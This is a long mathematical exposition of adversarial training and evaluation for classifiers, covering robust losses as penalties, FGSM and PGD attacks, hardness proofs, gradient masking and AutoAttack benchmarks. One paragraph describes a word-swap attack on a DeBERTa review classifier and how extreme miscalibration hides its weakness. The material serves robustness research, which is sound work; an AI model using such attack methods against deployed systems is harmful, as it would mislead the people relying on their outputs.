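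If the data are separable, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example with $w=(2,-1)$, the worst-case hinge loss is 0.4, but the hinge loss plus the penalty is 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The two differ by 0.5 because the hinge loss stays at zero while the adversary lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1.

Separable data are common in practice. Xu and colleagues note that some widely used kernels, which map the inputs into a richer space before a linear classifier separates them, always make the training data separable. A deep network that fits all its training labels similarly separates its training data.

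### A separate budget for each example

Adversarial training gives each input its own limit $\varepsilon$ rather than a budget shared across inputs, so the maximum splits into $n$ separate problems. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010), a master's thesis that reviews the known derivation, gives the resulting loss for Euclidean perturbations. The penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|$ is inside the hinge, as in the robust counterpart above, whereas the support vector machine adds its penalty outside.

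Suppose the classifier with $w=(2,-1)$ has three training examples, with margins of 1.5, 3.0 and −0.2. The table compares an adversary who may change each coordinate of every example by up to 0.3 with one who has a total of 0.9 to divide among the examples.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin without perturbation | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 | |
| Hinge loss without perturbation | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
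| Worst case, 0.3 for each example | 0.4 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Worst case, 0.9 shared | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The shared budget raises the loss more because the adversary can use all of it on the example that is already misclassified. The total loss is then 3.9, which is the unperturbed loss of 1.2 plus the penalty of 0.9 × 3. With separate limits, example 2 contributes nothing because its margin is more than $1+\varepsilon\|w\|_*=1.9$. If every example had a margin that large, the worst-case loss under separate limits would be zero and the penalty would have no effect.

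Large weights can even help to bring this about. Multiplying $w=(2,-1)$ by 5/3 raises the margin of example 1 from 1.5 to 2.5 and the adversary's shift from 0.9 to 1.5. The worst margin becomes 1 and the loss falls from 0.4 to 0, although a norm penalty would have risen. What counts is the distance to the decision boundary, measured as the margin divided by $\|w\|_*$. That distance is 0.5 before and after the change, and it exceeds the limit of 0.3. Once every training input is farther from the boundary than $\varepsilon$, larger weights can remove the worst-case hinge loss completely. (With cross-entropy the loss never quite reaches zero, but it shrinks roughly exponentially as the worst margin grows.)

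Xu and colleagues consider separate limits overly conservative, because every input can then suffer its worst disturbance at the same time. This objection is fair if the disturbances are measurement noise, which is unlikely to be at its worst for every example at once. But separate limits are the right model for an attacker who submits images one at a time, because the attacker does not have to divide a limit on total disturbance between them.

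Whether separate limits amount to a penalty in regression depends on the loss. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, give exact conditions. If the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals, every unit of shift adds a unit of loss, so the adversary adds exactly $n\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. With squared residuals $r_i^2$, each term becomes $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$, and the harm depends on how the residuals are spread over the examples. When each entry of $X$ may change by $\varepsilon$, the worst-case length of the residual vector lies between

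$$\|r\|_2+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\quad\text{and}\quad\|r\|_2+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

With 10,000 examples, the penalties in these two bounds differ by a factor of 100. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also found that when the equivalence fails, there may be no penalty strength at which the robust solution also solves the penalised problem.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) identifies cases in which adversarial training is equivalent to ridge regression or the Lasso. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that, like the Lasso, training against perturbations limited in the maximum norm produces sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero.

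The two-measurement example from the previous section shows how a weight can end up at zero. A typical positive input has A = 1 and B = 0.1. With non-negative weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and an adversary who can change each measurement by 0.2, its worst margin is

$$w_A+0.1\,w_B-0.2\,(w_A+w_B)=0.8\,w_A-0.1\,w_B.$$

Any weight on B now lowers the margin, although B was by far the better predictor on clean data. The weights that were most accurate on clean data, 1 and 40, give a worst-case margin of −3.2.

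### Linearising the loss of a network

A deep network does not have a single weight vector, but its loss has a gradient at each input, $g=\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)$, which can take the place of $w$ nearby. Write

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=L(\theta,x,y)+g\cdot\delta+R(\delta),$$

where the remainder $R(\delta)$ is whatever the linear approximation misses. Without the remainder, the inner maximisation is the linear problem again, and its value is $L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*$. For the maximum norm, the solution is

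$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. Shaham and colleagues derived it from the linearised problem and gave the matching steps for other norms. A Euclidean limit gives a step along the gradient, and a limit on the sum of absolute changes gives a step that changes only the one or few entries where the gradient is largest. Computing the gradient takes one extra forward and backward pass through the network, so they expected training to take about twice as long.

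Putting the linearised maximum into the outer problem gives

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big\|_*\Big],$$

which is ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The penalty discourages networks whose loss rises steeply around the training inputs.

The size of the remainder limits how far this objective can be from the true one. If the loss is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives $R(\delta)=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of $u^\top Hu$ over all $u$ with norm at most 1 and all points in the ball. Then the linearised maximum is within $\tfrac12M\varepsilon^2$ of the true maximum. The penalty shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and this error bound in proportion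 to $\varepsilon^2$, so the approximation is good for small enough perturbations.

The perturbations in use may be too large for the linear approximation to be accurate. With $d$ pixel values that can each change by $\varepsilon$, the squared length of $\delta$ can reach $d\varepsilon^2$. If the curvature in any direction is at most $\kappa$, the approximation error can be as large as $\tfrac12d\varepsilon^2\kappa$. That is about $35\kappa$ for MNIST digits with changes of 0.3, and about $1.5\kappa$ for CIFAR-10 images with changes of 8/255.

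Networks built from ReLUs have kinks, where second derivatives do not exist. A bound that still works in practice uses the change in the gradient along the way:

$$|R(\delta)|\le\varepsilon\max_{0\le t\le1}\big\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x+t\delta,y)-\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big\|_*.$$

The linearisation is therefore accurate when the gradient changes by a small fraction of its size between the input and the perturbed input. The near-linearity that Melamed and colleagues measured in adversarially trained networks would make this condition easier to meet.

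Even a linear classifier can have a large remainder, because the loss is not linear in the margin. In the example with a margin of 1.5, the hinge loss is flat, so its gradient is zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, and the linearised worst-case loss is 0, although the true value is 0.4. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, has a nonzero gradient everywhere, so FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation. The linearised estimate of the loss is still too low (0.37 against 0.44).

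For a network, FGSM can give the wrong perturbation. Suppose that along one input coordinate the loss is $1+\delta-4\delta^2$, with $\delta$ between −0.3 and 0.3. The gradient at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to 0.3, where the loss is 0.94, below its starting value of 1. The true maximum is about 1.06, at $\delta=0.125$, so training on the FGSM input would understate the worst case. An objective with the gradient penalty would overstate it, because the linearised value is 1.3. Networks trained on FGSM inputs can end up with a loss of roughly this shape and then fail under PGD, as the next section explains.

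### Convexity over all possible classifiers

Another problem with a network, besides the remainder, is that its loss is not convex in the parameters. For binary classification, mathematicians have recovered convexity by optimising directly over functions rather than over parameters. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) builds on this result.

Let the labels be 0 and 1, let a classifier $u$ give each input a value between 0 and 1, and let the loss be $|u(x)-y|$. For an input of class 0, the adversary looks for the largest value of $u$ within distance $\varepsilon$, and for an input of class 1 the smallest. Let $\varrho_0$ and $\varrho_1$ describe how the inputs of the two classes are distributed, each with a total weight equal to the share of its class. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus

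$$\int\Big(\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u-u(x)\Big)\,d\varrho_0(x)+\int\Big(u(x)-\inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u\Big)\,d\varrho_1(x),$$

where $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. This extra loss is $\varepsilon$ times the *adversarial total variation* of $u$. It is a penalty once more, and it measures how much the classifier's output can change close to the data.

In a small example, there are four possible inputs in a row, and the adversary can move an input to a neighbouring position. Half of the data are class 0 at position 1. The rest are class 1, with 0.2 of all the data at position 2 and 0.3 at position 4. The classifier with values (0, 1, 1, 1) makes no errors on clean data, but the adversary can flip its output for everything at positions 1 and 2, so its worst-case loss is 0.7. The classifier (0, 0, 1, 1) misclassifies position 2 even on clean data, but the adversary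 cannot cause any more errors, so its worst-case loss is 0.2, the lowest of any classifier.

The penalty is convex in $u$ because the supremum over a ball and minus the infimum are both maxima of functions that are linear in $u$. The earlier work also showed that rounding a solution of the convex problem at a suitable threshold gives an optimal classifier with only the values 0 and 1. The worst-case loss of $u$ equals the average of the worst-case losses after rounding $u$ at each threshold between 0 and 1, so at least one threshold gives a loss no greater than that of $u$.

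Bungert and Schmitt gave a dual formula for the penalty. The largest value of $u$ in a ball is also the largest average of $u$ under any probability distribution on the ball. They therefore let the adversary choose a distribution around each input, and call this choice a random walk. The penalty is then a maximum over pairs of random walks of an expression that is linear in $u$. For continuous functions that vanish at infinity, some pair always attains this maximum, and the maximising pairs give the subgradients, which replace the gradient wherever the penalty is not differentiable. For the larger space of bounded functions, where the solutions of the convex problem naturally lie, the penalty is a least upper bound that usually no pair attains, and they can describe subgradients only as limits. Fast algorithms for removing noise from images are based on similar dual formulas, and Bungert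 and Schmitt note that the same ideas apply to the convex adversarial problem.

None of this makes the training of network weights convex, because the variable in the convex problem is the function $u$, with a separate value for every possible input. Even for black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, that means $2^{784}$ values, a number with 237 digits. A network avoids this by computing $u$ from a manageable number of parameters, but its output is not a linear function of them, and convexity in $u$ does not carry over. (Some shallow networks do have convex reformulations, which a later section covers.)

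A network with two hidden units shows that the worst-case loss need not be convex in the parameters. Let $u(x)=\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x)$ for inputs between −1 and 1, with three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1, labelled 1, 0 and 1. The parameters (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give $u(x)=|x|$. If the adversary can move each input by 0.1, both settings have an average worst-case loss of 0.1. Averaging the two functions gives $|x|$ again, with the same loss, but averaging the parameters gives (0, 0), a network that outputs 0 everywhere and has a loss of 0.67. If the loss were convex in the parameters, it would be at most 0.1 at this midpoint.

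## How well projected gradient descent finds the worst perturbation

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the unperturbed input, and takes one large step, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to train their networks and to test them, so their case for robustness depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss.

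### The algorithm

When each pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the attack runs as follows.

1. Draw each entry of the starting perturbation $\delta_0$ at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at $x+\delta_t$.
3. Raise each pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ where the gradient is positive, and lower it by $\alpha$ where the gradient is negative.
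4. Move any entry of the perturbation that has left the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ back to the nearest end of the range. Do the same for pixel values that are no longer valid. This is the projection, $\Pi_S$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the budget allows, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

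$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\delta_t,y)\big).$$

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss, because it descends on the loss's negative. To train their MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack for 40 steps of 0.01, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. A pixel can therefore move at most 0.4 in total, too little to cross its allowed range of 0.6. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.

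PGD does much better than FGSM on the loss $1+\delta-4\delta^2$ from the previous section, where FGSM ended at a loss of 0.94. Starting from $\delta=0$ with steps of 0.05, PGD reaches $\delta=0.15$, where the gradient is negative, and then alternates between 0.10 and 0.15. The loss is 1.06 at both points, and the true maximum is 1.0625.

### What theory promises

The textbook theorems cover a slightly different algorithm, which steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Let $f(\delta)$ be the loss on one input, let $S$ be convex, and suppose that the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $\kappa$ times the distance moved. With a step size of $1/\kappa$, the next point $\delta_{t+1}$ is the point of $S$ that maximises

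$$q(\delta)=f(\delta_t)+\nabla f(\delta_t)\cdot(\delta-\delta_t)-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\delta-\delta_t\|^2,$$

a function that never exceeds $f$. Since $q$ curves downwards at the constant rate $\kappa$, its value at any other $\delta$ in $S$ is lower than at $\delta_{t+1}$ by at least $\tfrac\kappa2\|\delta-\delta_{t+1}\|^2$. Therefore

$$f(\delta_{t+1})\ \ge\ q(\delta)+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\delta-\delta_{t+1}\|^2\quad\text{for every }\delta\in S.$$

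Setting $\delta=\delta_t$ gives $f(\delta_{t+1})\ge f(\delta_t)+\tfrac\kappa2\|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|^2$, so every step that moves the point also raises the loss.

If $f$ is concave, set $\delta$ to the global maximum $\delta^*$. A concave function lies below its tangents, so $f(\delta^*)\le q(\delta^*)+\tfrac\kappa2\|\delta^*-\delta_t\|^2$, and combining the two inequalities gives

$$f(\delta^*)-f(\delta_{t+1})\le\tfrac\kappa2\big(\|\delta^*-\delta_t\|^2-\|\delta^*-\delta_{t+1}\|^2\big).$$

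Adding this up over $T$ steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last. Since the loss never falls, the gap between the maximum loss and the loss after $T$ steps is at most $\kappa\|\delta^*-\delta_0\|^2/(2T)$. The algorithm therefore approaches the global maximum from any starting point, so restarts are unnecessary.

Without concavity, the inequality is guaranteed only for $\delta=\delta_t$. The loss cannot rise forever on a bounded set, so the steps must shrink towards zero, and the algorithm settles at a stationary point, where another step would leave the perturbation unchanged. This point may be the global maximum, a poor local maximum or part of a flat region. The theorem does not limit how far the loss there can be below the global maximum.

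The loss of a ReLU network does not meet the conditions for even this weaker result, because its gradient jumps at the kinks. Signed steps are a further problem because they always have the same length, while steps in the textbook version get shorter as the gradient shrinks. This is why PGD kept alternating between 0.10 and 0.15 above. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that PGD's fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems.

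### Restarts in one dimension and in many

Take a single pixel whose change $d$ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with the loss

$$f(d)=\mathrm{ReLU}(d)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-d-0.5).$$

PGD's result depends entirely on where it starts:

| Start | Share of starts | End | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and −0.5 | 25% | −1 | 2 |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 25% | Does not move | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

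The global maximum is 2, and only a quarter of the starts lead to it. FGSM starts at 0 and would never find it. Restarts solve the problem here, since the probability that 20 of them all miss the maximum is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

Random restarts stop helping as the number of pixels grows. Suppose the loss is a sum of $k$ identical terms, one per pixel, and projected gradient descent maximises each term from only a quarter of that pixel's possible starting values. A run from a random start reaches the global maximum only if every pixel starts in the right quarter, which happens with probability $(1/4)^k$. With ten pixels, that is about one start in a million, and 100,000 restarts would all miss with a probability of 91%.

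With 784 pixels, as in MNIST, the global maximum is 1,568. The final loss of a run averages 784 with a standard deviation of about 20, and the best of 100,000 runs would typically reach about 870. The results would form a narrow cluster with no outliers, even though the maximum is almost twice as high. An attacker who noticed that the pixels don't interact could find that maximum by treating each one separately. In a trained network the pixels do interact, so this shortcut isn't available.

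### Why no fast method always succeeds

Finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so a better algorithm than PGD probably cannot remove the difficulty for every network. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proof of any "yes" answer. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

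Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the usual argument, which turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input $x$, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not $x$" becomes $1-x$. A clause with the three entries $q_1,q_2,q_3$ becomes

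$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.

Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. The device that Katz and colleagues first used to exclude these values did not work, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed. They replaced it with

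$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12,$$

which is zero when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1 and negative in between.

The network outputs the sum of all the $y$ and $z$ values. With $n$ clauses, this sum cannot exceed $n$, and it equals $n$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when the network's maximum output is $n$. The inputs range over a ball of radius 0.5 in the maximum norm, centred on a uniformly grey image, so this is a standard inner maximisation. A fast exact method for inner maximisation would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

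Limiting only the depth or only the width of the network does not help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks that are four units wide but can be very deep. The problem is easy when the network has few ReLUs, because once each ReLU's state (on or off) is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can solve the problem. With 20 ReLUs there are about a million combinations of states to check, and each additional ReLU doubles that number.

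NP-hardness describes the worst case over all networks. Networks trained on photographs could still be much easier to attack than networks built to encode logic puzzles.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that finding the worst perturbation is indeed easier for trained networks. For five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, starting from 100,000 random points in the ball and continuing until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

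The runs reached different maxima, about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the ball would be. Their directions from the image were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every such "first-order" attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power.

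Since 100,000 restarts of PGD failed to find a much higher loss on that image, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to one. If a share $p$ of starting points did, all the restarts would miss it with probability $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds 3 in 100,000. This bounds PGD's chance of finding a better maximum, but not how high the loss there could be.

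A region can be wide and still contain only a tiny share of the starts. In 784 dimensions, a cube 98% as wide as the ball in every direction fills only about one part in 7.6 million of the ball's volume, because $0.98^{784}\approx1.3\times10^{-7}$. If the starts that lead to the global maximum formed such a cube, 100,000 random restarts would have about a 1% chance of hitting it.

The narrow cluster of final losses is also weaker evidence than it looks. The sum of 784 one-pixel losses produces one too, and the end points of two runs on it are about 87° apart as seen from the centre. The global maximum of this sum is almost twice the best loss that PGD would find, so both patterns can appear even when PGD falls far short of the maximum.

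The accuracy figures of Mądry and colleagues show what extra effort achieved on whole test sets. In these tests the attacker had full access to the network:

| Attack | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% | |
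| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | |

On MNIST, running projected gradient descent from 20 starting points instead of one caused the network to misclassify about 280 more of the 10,000 test digits, and accuracy was still falling at the largest budget tested. The final losses on a given image may differ little between runs, but a small difference is enough to change the predicted label of an image already close to the decision boundary.

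CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM inputs had 0% accuracy under PGD. FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point of the ball that a single large step reaches. A network can achieve this by curving its loss so that it is low at that point but higher elsewhere in the ball, as in the example $1+\delta-4\delta^2$. PGD can find the higher loss because it recomputes the gradient after each step. Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable attack to train against when the perturbation limit is small, since the linear approximation is better there.

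### Checking PGD against the exact maximum

On small networks, researchers can check PGD against an exact answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each ReLU that might switch on or off within the ball, and uses an optimisation solver to search the combinations. For every test digit on several MNIST networks, the solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. In the table, "relaxation" means training that minimises a provable upper bound on the loss, a method covered in a later section.

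| Training | Limit | Errors without perturbation | Errors found by PGD | True worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Relaxation | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Relaxation | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Relaxation | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |

PGD came fairly close when the limit was small, but at 0.4 it failed to find an adversarial example for about 43% of the digits that the network classified correctly but that had one within the limit. For the network trained with PGD, it missed about 12% of such digits. PGD failed most often on digits whose smallest adversarial perturbation was close to the limit, because only a small part of the ball then contains adversarial examples and fewer starts lead to one. The paper notes that someone could exploit this to train a network that looks robust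 under PGD but isn't.

The solver could handle an NP-hard problem because few ReLUs can switch within a small ball. One of the relaxation-trained networks had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 of them might switch when the perturbation limit was 0.1. A PGD-trained network of the same design had 546 such ReLUs. For that network, the solver ran out of time on some digits, so the true error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

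In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison for an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation able to fool the network. Their MNIST network had three hidden layers of 24 units, small enough for an exact solver to find the true minimum in many cases. In the maximum norm, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's result, and in many cases 30% or 40% smaller. With a 12% gap, an image would seem safe at a limit of 0.1 if the smallest change the attack found was 0.11, although a change of 0.097 is enough to fool the network.

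They took the 12% average as support for the conjecture about first-order attacks. The failures are less reassuring, because random restarts barely helped. Gradient steps did find the true minimum when they started from a point shifted slightly towards it, but an attacker would have to know the answer to choose that point. The exact method also showed that adversarial training helped. On 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, training against PGD raised the average smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these values are exact, no future attack can reduce them.

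### Gradient masking

In all these examples, the gradient gave a useful direction from some starting points. A network can also withstand an attack because its gradients carry hardly any usable information, even though it has many adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Large output scores can also make PGD fail. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 changes no predicted label, but it can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to almost nothing. With two classes and a score lead of 2 for the correct one, the loss falls at a rate of about 0.12 per unit of lead. After the multiplication, the rate is about $10^{-85}$ per unit of the original lead. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and because PGD steps use the sign of the gradient, PGD does not move. The network is as easy to fool as before, but its measured robust accuracy can rise to its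 clean accuracy.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD achieved very little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack much more effective. They proposed a loss that is unaffected by such scaling. It divides the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negates the result. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged.

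Text classifiers have the same weakness. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model DeBERTa to judge whether film reviews were positive. An attack that swaps words for similar ones reduced its accuracy to 17.8%. When they rescaled its scores to make it extremely confident, its accuracy under the same attack was 54.4%, although the rescaling didn't change any review's label. Normalising the gradients during ordinary training, as some published methods do, unintentionally had a similar effect (47.2%). Most of these gains disappeared once the attacker scaled the scores back. The attack doesn't need gradients, but it relies on changes in the model's probabilities, which extreme confidence also hides.

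Gradient masking misled many researchers about how robust their defences were. Carlini and colleagues report that attackers had already broken seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Adversarial training with PGD withstood attacks much better.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. Its first component is Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

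Croce and Hein tested Auto-PGD on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. They also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes. The fixed-step runs levelled off, and Auto-PGD found higher losses for every number of steps they tested. So PGD had not been finding the worst perturbation for these networks. But the improvements were far smaller than those that broke the masked defences, and Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

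When both attacks used cross-entropy, the average accuracy of 43 networks trained for robustness in the maximum norm was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the best fixed-step version. Switching Auto-PGD to the new loss lowered the average to 48.5%. The choice of loss can therefore matter more than how well the attack maximises it, which a later section covers.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it can succeed where the gradient is useless. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the accuracy was lower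 than the original paper had reported. For 13 classifiers it was more than 10 points lower.

AutoAttack can still stop too early. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of its attacks far beyond their default limits on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The attacks usually found their best result after passing those limits, and for some images even 500 or 1,000 steps may have been too few. Liang and colleagues recommend a solver that reports how close its answer is to a stationary point. This would reveal an unfinished search, but it could not distinguish a poor local maximum from the global one.

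RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covers more than 120 models and also lists the best known accuracy for each, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure if another attack has done better. The difference can be small. An older copy of the table in Carlini's *Initial Query* shows one network at 58.63% under AutoAttack and 58.50% under a stronger test.

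Scores on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 have risen from 45.8% in 2017. RobustBench gives 59.53% for a 2019 network trained with additional unlabelled images. In May 2026, the top two networks on CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks benchmark results, were from two 2023 papers and scored 71.1% and 70.7%. The page lists only three entries, so the full leaderboard may well contain higher scores.

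An accuracy of 71.1% means the attacks fooled the best of these networks on almost three test images in ten. For the remaining images, AutoAttack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Proving that one of these images is safe requires an upper bound, which relaxations can provide.

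## Danskin's theorem and the gradient at an adversarial example

Once PGD has found a perturbation, adversarial training takes a step against the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the perturbed input. It holds the perturbation fixed when computing this gradient, even though a different perturbation may be the worst one after the step.

After a small parameter step, the adversary often gains little by changing the perturbation. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the only parameter and the perturbation $\delta$ lies between −2 and 2. At $\theta=1$, the worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, which gives a loss of 0.5. If $\theta$ falls to 0.9 and the perturbation stays at 1, the loss falls to 0.4. Switching to the new worst perturbation, $\delta=0.9$, raises the loss to 0.405, so the adversary recovers only 0.005 of the 0.1 reduction. If the step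 were one tenth as long, the adversary would recover one hundredth as much.

### The theorem and its proof

A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which this works. Take one training example, write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ for its loss, and let

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$$

be its worst-case loss. The theorem requires $S$ to be non-empty and compact, which for perturbations of an image means closed and bounded. It also requires $g$ to be continuous and to have a gradient in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and this gradient has to be continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ jointly.

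Any norm ball is compact. Compactness can fail when the adversary chooses something more complicated, such as a probability distribution over perturbations. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) therefore adds assumptions before using a result like Danskin's theorem.

The conclusion concerns the directional derivative, the rate at which $\phi$ changes as $\theta$ starts to move in a direction $h$:

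$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow0}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum at $\theta$. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$ and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. This is the gradient that adversarial training computes.

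The proof bounds the slope of $\phi$ in the direction $h$ from both sides. Let $\delta^*$ be any maximiser at $\theta$. It remains feasible when the parameters move, so $\phi(\theta+th)\ge g(\theta+th,\delta^*)$, with equality at $t=0$. The slope is therefore at least $h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$ for every maximiser $\delta^*$.

For the other side, let $\delta_t$ be a maximiser at $\theta+th$. It may not have been the worst perturbation at $\theta$, so $\phi(\theta)\ge g(\theta,\delta_t)$. By the mean value theorem, some $s$ between 0 and $t$ satisfies

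$$\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)\le g(\theta+th,\delta_t)-g(\theta,\delta_t)=t\,h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta+sh,\delta_t).$$

Because $S$ is compact, some subsequence of the $\delta_t$ converges to a point of $S$ as $t$ shrinks to zero, and by continuity that point is a maximiser at $\theta$. The gradient is jointly continuous, so along this subsequence the right-hand side divided by $t$ converges to the slope for that maximiser. The slope of $\phi$ therefore can't exceed the largest slope among the maximisers.

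### The convex version

If $g$ is also convex in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, as it is for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, any single maximiser is useful even when there are several. Let $u$ be the gradient at a maximiser $\delta^*$. For every other parameter value $\theta'$,

$$\phi(\theta')\ge g(\theta',\delta^*)\ge g(\theta,\delta^*)+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)=\phi(\theta)+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

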